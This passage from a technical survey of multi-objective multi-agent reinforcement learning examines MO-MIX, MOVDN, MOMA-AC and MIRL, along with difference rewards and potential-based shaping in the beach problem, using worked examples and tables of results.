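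For example, suppose a user weights two objectives equally, and the best future return the network has found for those weights is (3, 3), worth 3. For weights of (0.8, 0.2), it has found (7, 1), which is worth 4 to this user. If the current reward is (1, 0) and $\gamma$ is 0.9, an ordinary target would be (3.7, 2.7). MO-MIX's target is (7.3, 0.9), because the team could always act as if it had the other weights.

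The target is a vector, but the loss compares only weighted sums:

$$L = \mathbb{E}\big[\,|\mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{y} - \mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{Q}_{\text{tot}}|\,\big].$$

An estimate of (5.3, 2.9) would therefore have no loss in the example, since it and the target vector both score 4.1 with equal weights, even though each entry is wrong by 2. This does not harm a user with equal weights, but the search over $W$ may later use the same estimate for a user with weights of (0.8, 0.2), for whom it scores 4.82 and the target vector scores 6.02. Training on many neighbouring weightings probably limits such errors, because one smooth network must fit all of them.

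A more direct remedy is to compare the vectors entry by entry. MOVDN does this by minimising the squared distance between the estimate and the target. Sun, Jin and colleagues (2023) developed the algorithm in *Multi-Objective Order Dispatch for Urban Crowd Sensing with For-Hire Vehicles* for ride-hailing fleets whose cars also collect data on things like traffic and air quality. Earning fares conflicts with collecting good data because fares are concentrated in busy districts, while good data requires cars all over the city.

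### When an agent's choice differs from the team's

The agents in MO-MIX act on their own unmixed values. The monotonic tracks don't guarantee that the agents' choices agree with the joint action that maximises $\mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{Q}_{\text{tot}}$, although Hu and colleagues state that they do. Each track preserves the order of an agent's values for one objective, but separate tracks can change how much the objectives count relative to each other, and the weighted sum depends on this too.

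In an example with one agent, two actions and equal weights, the mixing network multiplies the agent's first value by 0.5 and its second by 2. Both tracks are monotonic because both multipliers are positive.

| | Agent's values | Agent's weighted score | Team's values | Team's weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Action A** | (2, 0) | 1 | (1, 0) | 0.5 |
| **Action B** | (0, 1.9) | 0.95 | (0, 3.8) | 1.9 |

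With equal weights on the two objectives, MO-MIX's action rule picks A because it uses the agent's score, although the team's estimate favours B by a wide margin. The team's estimate applies multipliers that turn the equal weights into weights of 0.2 and 0.8 on the agent's values, but the agent has no access to these multipliers. It picks A whenever the weight on the first objective is above about 0.49, but A is best for the team only above about 0.79, so the agent's choice differs from the team's best action for roughly 30% of all weightings.

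The guarantee still holds in two cases. If all the weight is on one objective, only one track matters and QMIX's argument applies. If one action is at least as good as another on every objective, monotonic tracks can't reverse their order. The guarantee can fail only when an agent must give up some of one objective to get more of another, and multi-objective algorithms are meant to handle these trade-offs.

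With additive mixing, the guarantee holds for every weighting. The weighted team value is then

$$\mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{Q}_{\text{tot}} = \mathbf{w} \cdot \sum_i \mathbf{Q}_i = \sum_i \mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{Q}_i,$$

and each agent maximises its own term. Sun and colleagues prove a slightly more general result for MOVDN. Its mixing network multiplies agent $i$'s whole vector by one positive number $\lambda_i$ and adds a vector $\mathbf{c}(s)$ that depends only on the state:

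$$\mathbf{Q}_{\text{tot}} = \sum_i \lambda_i \mathbf{Q}_i + \mathbf{c}(s).$$

Some agents can count for more than others, but an agent's objectives keep their relative sizes, so its best action stays the same. However, MOVDN can represent fewer team values than MO-MIX. In the fleet's reward, each extra car in a district adds less useful data than the one before, so two cars often do best by going to different districts. Each car's best choice then depends on the other's, and a sum can only approximate this dependence.

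MO-MIX could learn to avoid the disagreement. The agent's values could become (1, 0) and (0, 3.8), with both multipliers equal to 1. The team's values would stay the same, and the agent would pick B. But the loss depends only on the team's values, so it is equally low for both solutions and does not directly favor the one without the disagreement.

The disagreement may also affect the learning target. Checking every joint action would be slow, so algorithms of this kind usually let each agent pick its own best action when computing the target too. Suppose MO-MIX does this, and the agent's values in the example are the same for all weightings. Then the agent chooses B under any weight vector in $W$ that puts less than 0.49 on the first objective. The target would then be based on a future worth 1.9, while the agent, acting on equal weights, would play A and get 0.5.

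It isn't clear how often any of this happens in practice. Hu and colleagues don't measure it, though a check would take little computation for a small team, since three agents with five actions each have only 125 joint actions. They also argue that the convergence proof for the single-agent method carries over to MO-MIX, but their argument relies on the agreement between local and joint choices and doesn't cover team values that a monotonic network can't represent. Sun and colleagues prove convergence for their own learning rule, but only when values are stored exactly in a table, so the proof doesn't cover the neural networks they use.

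### Evening out the front

Some trade-offs are harder to learn than others. A walking robot can save energy by standing still, but moving fast on little energy takes much more practice. A network trained equally on all weightings may therefore learn many solutions for the easy trade-offs and few for the others.

MO-MIX counters this with what Hu and colleagues call an exploration guide. With two objectives, a weight vector corresponds to an angle between 0 and 90 degrees, and the algorithm divides this range into four equal parts. It keeps a list of the undominated solutions found so far and trains more often on weights from the parts where solutions are sparse. It clears the list periodically because old entries may no longer match what the network does. When Hu and colleagues removed the guide, MO-MIX did worse on all four of their measures.

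However, the guide can't fill every gap. If the middle of the front holds only a compromise that no weighting selects, like the mining company's mixed site, that region looks sparse and gets extra training that finds no new solution.

### One network against 41 training runs

Hu and colleagues compared MO-MIX with a loop that trains a new QMIX team for each weighting, much as MOMAPPO does with MAPPO. Their main task was their own two-objective version of Simple Spread, in which agents move around a plane and try to cover a set of landmarks. MO-MIX's figures are averages over five runs.

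| | MO-MIX | Loop, 41 weightings | Loop, 101 weightings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training episodes | 75,000 | 1,025,000 | 2,525,000 |
| Weightings tested | 81 | 41 | 101 |
| Undominated solutions | 40.4 | 17 | 21 |
| Hypervolume | 11,081 | 9,448 | 9,792 |
| Sparsity (lower is denser) | 44 | 467 | 236 |

MO-MIX had 17% more hypervolume than the 41-team loop with less than a tenth of the training. It found more solutions partly because it tested more weightings, but the share that survived was also higher, at 50% compared with 41% for the 41-team loop and 21% for the longer loop.

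Many of the loop's separate runs must have fallen short of the best team for their weights. If every run had found that team, a single network could at most have matched the loop at those weights. The gaps between weightings can't explain much of the difference, because the longer loop used a finer grid than MO-MIX and still had less hypervolume. Hu and colleagues say that the runs often settled on solutions that were easy to reach, so several teams ended up nearly identical. This fits the result for MOMAPPO's walkers, where only four of 20 teams survived. MO-MIX can escape such solutions more easily because it also learns from steps it took under other weights.

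The comparison isn't perfectly even. Each team in the loop had 25,000 episodes to learn one weighting, while MO-MIX's network had 75,000 in total. Longer separate runs might have narrowed the gap, but they would have required even more training. The loop also seems to have gone through its weightings only once, so its variation between runs is unknown.

A second test used a StarCraft battle with two Stalkers and three Zealots on each side. MO-MIX trained for 5 million steps and the loop for 41 million. MO-MIX had 18% more hypervolume and found 18.4 undominated solutions on average, against the loop's 10. If Hu and colleagues again tested 81 weightings, about a quarter of each method's solutions were undominated, so the evidence that MO-MIX finds a more varied set is weaker here than in Simple Spread. MO-MIX needed far less training than the loop in both tests.

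### Limits of the design

MO-MIX chooses an action by comparing the weighted scores of all possible actions, so it needs a short list of them. A robot arm that can turn by any angle has no such list. MOMA-AC, a later algorithm, handles continuous actions by training a separate policy network. When Xia and Herrmann used MO-MIX as a baseline in 2026, they had to divide continuous movements into discrete ones, and it achieved a lower hypervolume than most of the other algorithms in the comparison.

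Linear utility is also needed to guarantee that the agents' separate choices are best for the team, even with additive mixing. Suppose two agents can each contribute (4, 0), (0, 4) or (1.5, 1.5) to the team's total, and the team wants the highest possible lower entry, as in Ingenious. If each agent applies this rule to its own vector, both pick (1.5, 1.5), for a total of (3, 3). They would get (4, 4) if one picked (4, 0) and the other (0, 4), but neither can discover this from its own values.

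The third restriction is that the whole team shares one reward vector. Hu and colleagues define the reward this way, although *Achieving Equilibrium under Utility Heterogeneity* describes MO-MIX as a method for individual rewards. With individual rewards, each agent would have its own value vector, and the tracks would have no single team value to estimate. All agents also receive the same weights. *Learning Coordinated Preference for Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* relaxes this by letting each agent learn its own weight vector.

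Hu and colleagues tested only two objectives. Adding a third requires just one more track in the mixing network, but the same spacing of weights would give 3,321 weightings instead of 81. The network would have to generalise across far more trade-offs from a similar amount of experience, and the four angular parts of the exploration guide would need replacing.

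## Continuous actions: the MOMA-AC actor-critic

MO-MIX needs a short list of actions, but a motor that can apply any torque between -1 and 1 has infinitely many. Dividing that range into 11 levels would give a six-motor robot 1,771,561 joint actions and still leave gaps of 0.2 between levels.

Actor-critic algorithms do not need to list every possible action, because they train two kinds of network. The actor takes an observation and outputs an action, and the critic estimates the value of that action. The critic's output varies smoothly with the action, so the algorithm can calculate which small change in the action would raise the estimate and adjust the actor accordingly. DDPG (deep deterministic policy gradient) uses one actor and one critic. *Efficient Continuous Control with Double Actors and Regularized Critics* (2021) explains that DDPG learns an actor because searching a continuous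 range for the best action takes a lot of computation. DDPG's critic tends to overestimate values, and the actor then learns to prefer the overrated actions. *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods* (2018) introduced TD3 (twin delayed DDPG), which trains two critics and uses the lower estimate in the learning target. TD3 also adds a little noise to the next action in the target and updates the actor less often than the critics.

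*MOMA-AC* (Callaghan, Mason and Mannion, 2025) extended both algorithms to teams with vector rewards, as MOMA-DDPG and MOMA-TD3. Like MO-MIX, they assume a team reward and linear utility, and they use one set of networks for all weightings.

### One critic for the team, one actor output per agent

The critic takes the joint observation $\mathbf{o}$, the joint action $\mathbf{a}$ and the weight vector $\mathbf{w}$ as input. Its output, $\mathbf{Q}(\mathbf{o}, \mathbf{a}, \mathbf{w})$, estimates the team's return for each objective. The agents share an actor network that has a separate output layer for each agent. Agent $i$ chooses $a_i = \pi_i(o_i, \mathbf{w})$ from its own observation and the weights.

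At the start of each training episode, the algorithm draws a weight vector at random and keeps it until the episode ends. Like MO-MIX, it learns from random samples of stored steps, each with its reward vector and weights. For a sampled step with reward vector $\mathbf{r}$ and next joint observation $\mathbf{o}'$, the actor first calculates the next joint action $\mathbf{a}'$. MOMA-TD3 then forms the target

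$$\mathbf{y} = \mathbf{r} + \gamma\,\bar{\mathbf{Q}}_{j^*}(\mathbf{o}', \mathbf{a}', \mathbf{w}), \qquad j^* = \arg\min_{j \in \{1,2\}} \mathbf{w} \cdot \bar{\mathbf{Q}}_j(\mathbf{o}', \mathbf{a}', \mathbf{w}).$$

The bars mark slowly updated copies of the two critics, which keep the target from shifting at every training step. MOMA-DDPG has only one critic, so it has nothing to choose between. Both critics in MOMA-TD3 learn from the same target, and the loss adds up their squared errors over the $d$ objectives:

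$$L = \sum_{j=1}^{2} \sum_{k=1}^{d} \big(Q_{j,k}(\mathbf{o}, \mathbf{a}, \mathbf{w}) - y_k\big)^2 .$$

This loss, like MOVDN's, compares the vectors entry by entry, so it avoids the weakness of MO-MIX's weighted sums. But squared errors depend on units, so an objective with errors ten times as large counts a hundred times as much. *Momba* (Štafa, Heiskanen and colleagues, 2026), a single-agent algorithm for continuous actions, reduces this problem by dividing each reward entry by the largest return seen so far for that objective.

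The weights turn the vector into a single number only when the algorithm trains the actor. If $\phi$ stands for the actor's parameters, agent $i$ follows the gradient

$$\nabla_\phi J_i = \mathbb{E}\Big[\nabla_\phi \pi_i(o_i, \mathbf{w}) \sum_{k=1}^{d} w_k\, \nabla_{a_i} Q_{1,k}(\mathbf{o}, \mathbf{a}, \mathbf{w})\Big],$$

where $a_i$ is the actor's current choice and the teammates' actions come from the stored step. The sum measures how the team's weighted value would change if agent $i$ changed its action slightly. Suppose a little more torque raises the speed estimate at a rate of 3 and lowers the energy estimate at a rate of 2. With a weight of 0.7 on speed, the sum is 2.1 - 0.6 = 1.5, so the actor learns to apply more torque. With a weight of 0.3, it is 0.9 - 1.4 = -0.5, and the actor learns to apply less.

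In MO-MIX, an agent's own values can rank actions differently from the team's values. This conflict can't arise in MOMA-AC, which has no separate values for each agent. Agents can still settle on a suboptimal joint action, because each update changes one agent's action and holds the others fixed. For example, with a weight of 0.7 on cost, the employer's two commuters could both keep taking the train.

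### The lower of two vectors

With scalar rewards, "the lower of two critics" is unambiguous, but with vector rewards an algorithm could take either the minimum for each objective separately or the whole vector from the critic with the lower weighted value. Suppose the current reward is (1, 1), $\gamma$ is 0.9, and the critics estimate the future return as (10, 2) and (6, 8). With equal weights, the critics' weighted values are 6 and 7.

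| Rule | Future value used | Target | Weighted target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum per objective | (6, 2) | (6.4, 2.8) | 4.6 |
| Critic with the lower weighted value | (10, 2) | (10, 2.8) | 6.4 |

Callaghan and colleagues call their target a "pointwise minimum", which suggests the first rule, but their equations use the second. The earlier single-agent versions of TD3 in *PD-MORL* (2022) and *Sample-Efficient Multi-Objective Learning via Generalized Policy Improvement Prioritization* (2023) also choose the critic by its weighted value.

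The second rule is the more faithful extension of TD3. Multiplying its target by the weights gives

$$\mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{y} = \mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{r} + \gamma \min_j \mathbf{w} \cdot \bar{\mathbf{Q}}_j(\mathbf{o}', \mathbf{a}', \mathbf{w}),$$

which is the ordinary TD3 target for the scalar reward $\mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{r}$. The minimum per objective can never give a higher weighted target, and it gives a lower one whenever each critic is lower on a different objective with a positive weight. In the example it combines the pessimistic halves of two estimates into a future that neither critic predicted. Even with scalar rewards, taking the lower critic can lead to underestimation, according to *Adaptively Calibrated Critic Estimates for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), so a still lower target is probably undesirable.

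The second rule can leave a single entry too high. The first entry of the chosen vector is 10, while the other critic estimates 6. This has little effect on the actor, which uses only the weighted sum, but it could mislead an engineer who reads the entries to diagnose the robot's behaviour.

Since the actor uses only the weighted sum, a critic could learn that sum directly instead of the vector. Štafa and colleagues compared the two designs on seven single-agent tasks and found nearly identical hypervolume. Both critics took the weights as input and learned a distribution of returns rather than just the average. This suggests that with linear utility, a vector critic may not produce better policies than a scalar one, though the comparison hasn't been repeated with teams. The vector is still useful for diagnosis and for methods like MO-MIX that reuse an estimate under other weights.

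### Dividing a robot among agents

To test MOMA-AC, Callaghan and colleagues combined two existing extensions of MuJoCo, a physics simulator. One divides a robot's joints among several agents, and the other returns separate rewards for separate objectives. They used three simulated robots:

- Hopper, a single leg, with one or three agents. Its objectives are forward speed and height.
- HalfCheetah, a flat two-legged runner, with one, two or six agents. Its objectives are forward speed and low effort.
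- Walker, a two-legged walker, with one or two agents and the same objectives as HalfCheetah.

All agents receive the same two-entry reward. Each agent observes the positions and velocities of its own joints and of any joint one link away. The number of joints stays the same when agents are added, so the experiment tests how well a team can jointly control one robot rather than how well it can handle a growing system.

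Each of the two baselines lacks part of MOMA-AC's design. In the first, each agent learns independently with its own weight-conditioned version of TD3, without a shared critic or actor. The second trains a new team for each weighting with multi-agent TD3, as MOMAPPO does with MAPPO. *Reducing Overestimation Bias in Multi-Agent Domains Using Double Centralized Critics* (2019) had already combined twin critics with centralised training for scalar rewards.

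Each configuration ran for 500,000 steps with ten random seeds. Callaghan and colleagues then tested 100 evenly spaced weightings for five episodes each and kept the undominated average returns. The table shows the mean hypervolume in millions, measured from the reference point (-1000, -1000). With one agent, the independent baseline is identical to MOMA-TD3.

| Robot | Agents | MOMA-TD3 | MOMA-DDPG | Independent | Loop |
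|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 1 | 3.11 | 2.33 | – | 2.09 |
| HalfCheetah | 2 | 3.45 | 1.74 | 2.44 | 2.11 |
| HalfCheetah | 6 | 2.94 | 1.01 | 1.96 | 2.36 |
| Hopper | 1 | 2.30 | 2.22 | – | 1.27 |
| Hopper | 3 | 2.19 | 3.34 | 1.25 | 1.38 |
| Walker | 1 | 1.60 | 1.40 | – | 1.23 |
| Walker | 2 | 1.87 | 1.84 | 1.39 | 1.30 |

MOMA-TD3 beat both baselines in every configuration. The hypervolume reference point makes its lead look smaller, because a HalfCheetah that never moves has a return of (0, 0) and already gets a hypervolume of 1 million. With six agents, MOMA-DDPG therefore did about as well on average as a robot that doesn't move. Expected utility shows the gap more clearly: 1,638 for MOMA-TD3, 1,162 for the loop, 576 for independent agents and 108 for MOMA-DDPG.

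The comparison with the loop is less informative than the one for MO-MIX, where the loop had more than ten times as much training. Here the learning curves of all methods end at 500,000 steps, so the loop probably had to divide that budget among its weightings. It found fewer than three undominated policies on average in every configuration, while MOMA-TD3 found about 20 on HalfCheetah. The number of policies is a poor measure of their quality, though. With six agents, the independent learners found 21 undominated policies, slightly more than MOMA-TD3, but their hypervolume was a third lower.

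### What happens as agents are added

On HalfCheetah, MOMA-TD3's hypervolume rose when two agents replaced one, but was 15% lower with six agents than with two. MOMA-DDPG lost more than half of its hypervolume between one agent and six. Of the two baselines, independent agents beat the loop with two agents but lost to it with six. The loop's teams had a centralised critic and the independent agents did not, so the reversal suggests that coordination became more important relative to sharing experience across weightings.

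Callaghan and colleagues attribute MOMA-TD3's robustness to its twin critics. On average, these critics slightly underestimated the utility the agents achieved, by 4 on Hopper, 3 on Walker and 38 on HalfCheetah. MOMA-DDPG's single critic overestimated it by 63 on Hopper, 23 on Walker and about 12,000 on HalfCheetah. The last figure has a standard deviation of 34,000, so a few extreme cases probably account for most of it. The explanation is plausible, but the two algorithms also differ in how often they update the actor and whether they add noise to the target. Separating these effects would require an experiment that changed only the number of critics.

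Hopper doesn't fit the explanation as well. With three agents, MOMA-DDPG had 52% more hypervolume than MOMA-TD3, even though its critic overestimated utility. Callaghan and colleagues report no detectable difference between the two algorithms on this robot. But their test, Welch's t-test, gives p-values just under 0.05 for both hypervolume and expected utility when applied to the published means and standard deviations, with MOMA-DDPG ahead on both. This is weak evidence given the number of comparisons, but it is some reason to check whether twin critics help before using them.

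### One actor for every trade-off

Sharing one actor may also have a cost. A fast gait and an efficient one can need very different movements, so training for one weighting may undo what the network learned for another. Thakar and Tumer (2026), in *Cultivating Divergent Multi-Objective Expertise in Multiagent Systems via Expert Ensembles*, replaced each agent's output layer in MOMA-TD3 with four small "expert" networks. A further network takes the weight vector and determines how much each expert contributes to the final action:

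$$a_i = \sum_{m=1}^{4} \alpha_{i,m}(\mathbf{w})\, E_{i,m}(h_i),$$

where $h_i$ contains the features calculated from agent $i$'s observation, $E_{i,m}$ is an expert's proposed action, and the shares $\alpha_{i,m}$ sum to one. On a four-legged robot controlled by two agents, this gave 22% more hypervolume than a MOMA-TD3 actor with the same number of parameters. The result comes from one task and five seeds, and Thakar and Tumer call it preliminary. They did not measure whether different weightings really interfered with each other in the original actor. Blending has a risk of its own, because if one expert proposes a torque of 1 and another proposes -1, equal shares give a torque of 0, which neither recommends.

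Another option is to keep separate policies and reuse their parts. *Pareto-Guided Exploration for Multi-Objective Multiagent Learning* (Dixit and Tumer, 2026) trains agents under several weight vectors and keeps an archive of those that have contributed to undominated teams. It reports better coverage of the Pareto front in cooperative tasks with continuous actions.

### Beyond shared rewards and two linear objectives

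The agents shared one reward vector in all of Callaghan and colleagues' tests. They explain that few simulators combine continuous actions with several agents and objectives, and theirs allows only full cooperation. With individual rewards, the critic would have to estimate a value vector for each agent, and each agent would follow the gradient of its own utility. *Achieving Equilibrium under Utility Heterogeneity* addresses part of this problem for agents that have private utility functions and do not communicate while acting.

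Nonlinear utility would require a different formula in the actor's update. The networks would also need past rewards as an input, as in Ingenious, because the critic estimates only future rewards. Callaghan and colleagues list nonlinear utilities as future work.

They also tested only two objectives. Choosing training weights at random becomes less effective as objectives are added. If the weights are drawn uniformly, a particular objective gets more than half of the total weight in one in two episodes with two objectives, and in one in 32 with six. A user who cares mainly about one of six objectives would therefore rely on a small share of the training, unless the algorithm sampled such weights more often.

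## Which agent helped which objective: the beach problem and MIRL

The critic in MOMA-AC estimates how well the whole team will do on each objective, but not how much each agent contributes. Working out those contributions is called credit assignment. With several objectives, an agent can help the team on one and harm it on another. A single weighted credit adds the two effects together, so an action with a large benefit and a large harm can look the same as an action that changed nothing.

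### Tourists on a beach

In the beach problem, each tourist is an agent that starts the day at a hotel on one section of a beach and can stay in that section or move to a neighbouring one. Mannion, Devlin and colleagues (2018) introduced the two-objective version in *Reward shaping for knowledge-based multi-objective multi-agent reinforcement learning* because they wanted a test with a known Pareto front, which no multi-objective stochastic game had at the time.

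A section is most pleasant when its number of visitors equals its capacity $\psi$, and when it has as many tourists of type m as of type f. If section $b$ has $x_b$ visitors, $m_b$ of type m and $f_b$ of type f, its rewards for capacity and mixture are

$$L_{\text{cap}}(b) = x_b\, e^{-x_b/\psi}, \qquad L_{\text{mix}}(b) = \frac{\min(m_b, f_b)}{m_b + f_b}.$$

These are the formulas in MOMAland. The original version also divides the mixture reward by the number of sections.

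The smaller of the two tests by Mannion and colleagues has 50 tourists, 35 of type m and 15 of type f, on five beach sections with a capacity of 3 each. There are far more tourists than places, so the best plans crowd most of them into one section and keep the other four quiet. Putting three tourists in each quiet section gives the highest capacity reward, while putting one of each type there gives the highest mixture reward. The two ends of the Pareto front therefore differ by one tourist in each quiet section.

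### Local, team and difference rewards

A designer can reward a tourist in at least three ways. A local reward is the vector for the tourist's own section. A team reward is the sum of the vectors for all sections. A difference reward is the team reward minus what the team would have received without that tourist:

$$\mathbf{D}_i = \mathbf{G}(\mathbf{a}) - \mathbf{G}(\mathbf{a}_{-i}),$$

where $\mathbf{G}$ is the team's reward vector and $\mathbf{a}_{-i}$ contains everyone's action except that of agent $i$. In other problems, the designer may replace the agent's action with a default one, since removing the agent may make no sense. On the beach, the calculation is short because a tourist affects only one section and all the others cancel.

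Suppose each quiet section has one tourist of each type and everyone else is in the middle. A type m tourist in the middle could instead become the third visitor in a quiet section. The table gives the [capacity, mixture] rewards for each choice.

| Choice | Local reward | Team reward | Difference reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in the crowded middle | [0.000, 0.262] | [4.107, 2.262] | [0.000, -0.006] |
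| Join a quiet section | [1.104, 0.333] | [4.184, 2.102] | [0.077, -0.167] |

The quiet section has the higher local reward for both objectives, so a tourist with local rewards should go there whatever the weights. If many tourists do the same, the quiet sections fill up. The difference reward shows that this tourist would help with capacity but harm the mixture more. With equal weights, the two entries reduce to a single credit of -0.045, which no longer shows the help with capacity. The type f tourist already in that section would have a difference reward of [0.077, 0.333], although all three visitors there have the same local reward.

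The team reward ranks the tourist's choices correctly, and moving to the quiet section changes it by [0.077, -0.160], the same amount by which it changes the difference reward. But the team reward also changes when anyone else moves. If each tourist explores 5% of the time, two or three of the other 49 will choose at random on a typical day, and each of them can change the team reward by a similar amount. The tourist has to learn the effect of its own choice from a very noisy signal.

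Mannion and colleagues proved that difference rewards don't change how an agent's actions rank on each objective when the other agents' actions stay fixed. The subtracted term doesn't depend on the agent's own action, so subtracting it shifts the rewards for all of the agent's actions by the same vector and leaves Pareto dominance between them unchanged. But the proof covers only the immediate rewards in one state. In a longer task, an agent's action can affect where the other agents end up, and so change the terms that the algorithm subtracts at later steps.

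### Results with 50 and 100 tourists

In 2016, Yliniemi and Tumer were the first to study credit assignment with several agents and objectives. According to Mannion and colleagues, the two compared local, team and difference rewards in a congestion problem and a robot coordination problem, and found that difference rewards led to faster learning and better solutions. Yliniemi and Tumer couldn't measure how far those solutions were from the best possible ones, because nobody knew the true Pareto fronts.

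Mannion and colleagues found the beach's true Pareto front by calculating the rewards for every way of distributing the two types among the sections. They then trained independent Q-learners in 50 runs of 10,000 one-step episodes, weighting the two objectives equally. A larger test had 100 tourists and a capacity of 5 per section. The table shows how many Pareto-optimal outcomes the tourists reached across all runs and the average hypervolume per run.

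| Reward | Optimal outcomes, 50 tourists | Hypervolume | Optimal outcomes, 100 tourists | Hypervolume |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference | 12 of 12 | 1.974 | 16 of 19 | 3.323 |
| Team | 0 | 1.427 | 0 | 2.158 |
| Local | 0 | 1.187 | 0 | 1.939 |
| None (random choices) | 0 | 1.377 | 0 | 1.609 |
| True Pareto front | 12 | 1.980 | 19 | 3.347 |

With 50 tourists, learning from local rewards was worse than choosing at random. The advantage of difference rewards over team rewards grew with the number of agents, from 38% to 54% of hypervolume, as one would expect if the other agents' choices are the main source of noise.

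The table counts every optimal outcome reached during training. Agents with difference rewards reached 12, even though all the agents trained with equal weights, but this doesn't mean that a user could choose among 12 learned policies. Mannion and colleagues also normalised each kind of reward by its own range before applying the weights. In the smaller test, equal weights made one unit of mixture worth 9.6 units of capacity under team reward but only 6.3 under difference rewards, so the agents were pursuing somewhat different trade-offs. This can't explain why the team reward never led to an optimal outcome, because for any pair of positive weights, at least one of the best outcomes is Pareto-optimal.

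Felten and colleagues repeated part of this experiment in MOMAland, with the same 50 and 100 tourists and equal weights. Team reward again beat local reward, which MOMAland calls individual reward. In both cases the tourists did better early in training than later, when they were exploring less. Felten and colleagues conclude that independent learners need some further way to coordinate, but they did not test difference rewards. According to the Farama Foundation's *MO-Beach* page, the environment uses individual reward by default, although it did worse than team reward in both studies.

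The advantage of difference rewards also held in a more realistic problem. Mannion and colleagues had nine agents set the output of nine electricity generators for 24 hours, while a tenth generator covered the remaining demand. The objectives were to reduce fuel cost, reduce emissions, and keep the tenth generator within its limits.

| Reward or method | Cost (million dollars) | Emissions (100,000 lb) |
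|---|---|---|
| Local | 4.11 | 28.83 |
| Team | 2.76 | 3.91 |
| Difference | 2.66 | 3.33 |
| Genetic algorithm | 2.52 | 3.10 |

The genetic algorithm from earlier work still had about 5% lower costs and 7% lower emissions than the best learning agents. But when a randomly chosen generator failed halfway through training, the agents with difference rewards adapted fastest.

### What potential-based shaping preserves

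Calculating a difference reward requires the exact formula for the team's reward, as well as the state and everyone's actions. Potential-based shaping requires only a designer's hunch about which states are promising. The designer gives each state $s$ a potential $\Phi(s)$, and the agent receives an extra reward of

$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

for moving from $s$ to $s'$. Over a long run, the intermediate potentials cancel. Mannion, Devlin and colleagues (2017), in *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, used this to prove that shaping doesn't change the Pareto front. If each objective $j$ has its own potential $\Phi_j$, entry $j$ of every policy's value vector changes by $-\Phi_j(s_0)$, where $s_0$ is the starting state. All the vectors move together, so none starts or stops dominating another. The same argument works for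 a single potential added to the weighted sum.

In episodes of limited length, the final potential must be zero, since otherwise policies that end in different states receive different bonuses. This matters a great deal in the beach problem, where episodes have one step. A bonus for ending in the middle section leaves the problem unchanged only if an extra final step subtracts it.

The 2017 paper tested shaping on a single-agent task in which a submarine trades the value of a treasure against the time needed to reach it. A helpful potential sped up learning and a misleading one slowed it down, but the final policies were the same. With or without shaping, the submarine using linear weights learned 2 of the 10 Pareto-optimal policies on the original map and all 10 on a map with a convex front.

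With several agents, shaping also preserves the set of Nash equilibria, but it can change which equilibrium the agents reach. On the beach, adding a potential that drew everyone to the middle section raised the team-reward learners' hypervolume from 1.427 to 1.826 with 50 tourists and from 2.158 to 2.852 with 100. A potential that spread them evenly lowered it from 2.158 to 1.967 with 100 tourists. In the generator problem, a potential that encouraged low output raised the final cost from $2.76 million to $2.92 million. Shaping is therefore safer than an arbitrary bonus, but a potential based on a wrong guess can still worsen a team's results.

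### Learning the counterfactual

Xia and Herrmann's MIRL (Meta-Gradient Informed Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning) replaces the known reward formula with a learned critic. Like the critic in MOMA-AC, it estimates the team's future return for each objective, $\mathbf{Q}(\mathbf{o}, \mathbf{a})$, from the joint observation $\mathbf{o}$ and joint action $\mathbf{a}$.

The credit calculation extends COMA (counterfactual multi-agent policy gradients), a single-objective algorithm from 2018. Instead of removing agent $i$, it asks how the team would do on average if the agent chose again from its current policy $\pi_i$ while the others kept their actions:

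$$\mathbf{b}_i = \mathbb{E}_{a_i' \sim \pi_i}\big[\mathbf{Q}(\mathbf{o}, (a_i', \mathbf{a}_{-i}))\big], \qquad \mathbf{A}_i = \mathbf{Q}(\mathbf{o}, \mathbf{a}) - \mathbf{b}_i .$$

The vector $\mathbf{A}_i$ contains the agent's credit for each objective. With continuous actions, averaging exactly over every alternative is impossible, so Xia and Herrmann estimate the average from eight sampled actions. They call the version that uses only this credit and the team's weights MO-COMA.

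Suppose an agent is equally likely to move to a landmark or stay where it is. The critic estimates the team's return for [task, energy] as [-2, -1] if it moves and [-5, 0] if it stays. The baseline is [-3.5, -0.5], so the credit is [1.5, -0.5] for moving and [-1.5, 0.5] for staying. If the team weights the task at 0.25 and energy at 0.75, both weighted credits are zero. These credits then don't change the agent's policy, even though its choice makes a large difference to both objectives.

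But zero is also the right answer for that team, because both actions have a weighted value of -1.25. Moreover, a scalar version of COMA would have calculated the same credit, since

$$\mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{A}_i = \mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{Q}(\mathbf{o}, \mathbf{a}) - \mathbb{E}_{a_i' \sim \pi_i}\big[\mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{Q}(\mathbf{o}, (a_i', \mathbf{a}_{-i}))\big].$$

If the critics are accurate and every agent uses the team's fixed weights, keeping the credit as a vector doesn't change what the agents learn. It does make the credit easier to inspect and lets a later step combine the entries differently.

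### Individual weights and the meta-gradient

MIRL gives each agent its own weight vector $\boldsymbol{\omega}_i$ and trains its policy on $\boldsymbol{\omega}_i \cdot \mathbf{A}_i$. In the example, an agent with a weight of 0.4 on the task would get a credit of 0.3 for moving, so it would learn to move more often. These weights only affect the agent's learning. They don't describe its preferences, as a driver's weights on time and tolls would, and the user still judges the result by the team's weights, $\boldsymbol{\omega}_{\text{team}}$.

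In the static version, MIRL-S, each agent has one weight vector, which starts close to the team's. The algorithm stores it as a list of unrestricted numbers $\boldsymbol{\eta}_i$, and a softmax function turns these into positive weights that sum to one. Training repeats three steps:

1. Run the team, calculate each agent's credit vector and update the policy using the agents' individual weights.
2. Run the updated team to collect new experience, and calculate the credits again.
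3. Use the team's weights on the new credits to judge the update, and adjust the individual weights accordingly.

The third step uses a meta-gradient, which measures how a change to the learning process would affect the result of learning. All $N$ agents share one policy network, with an identifier that lets it treat them differently. Let $\mathbf{g}_{i,j}$ be the direction in which agent $i$'s credit for objective $j$ would move the network's parameters, and $\mathbf{h}$ the direction that the new experience shows to be good for the team. With a learning rate of $\alpha$, the meta-gradient used to adjust $\eta_{i,j}$ is

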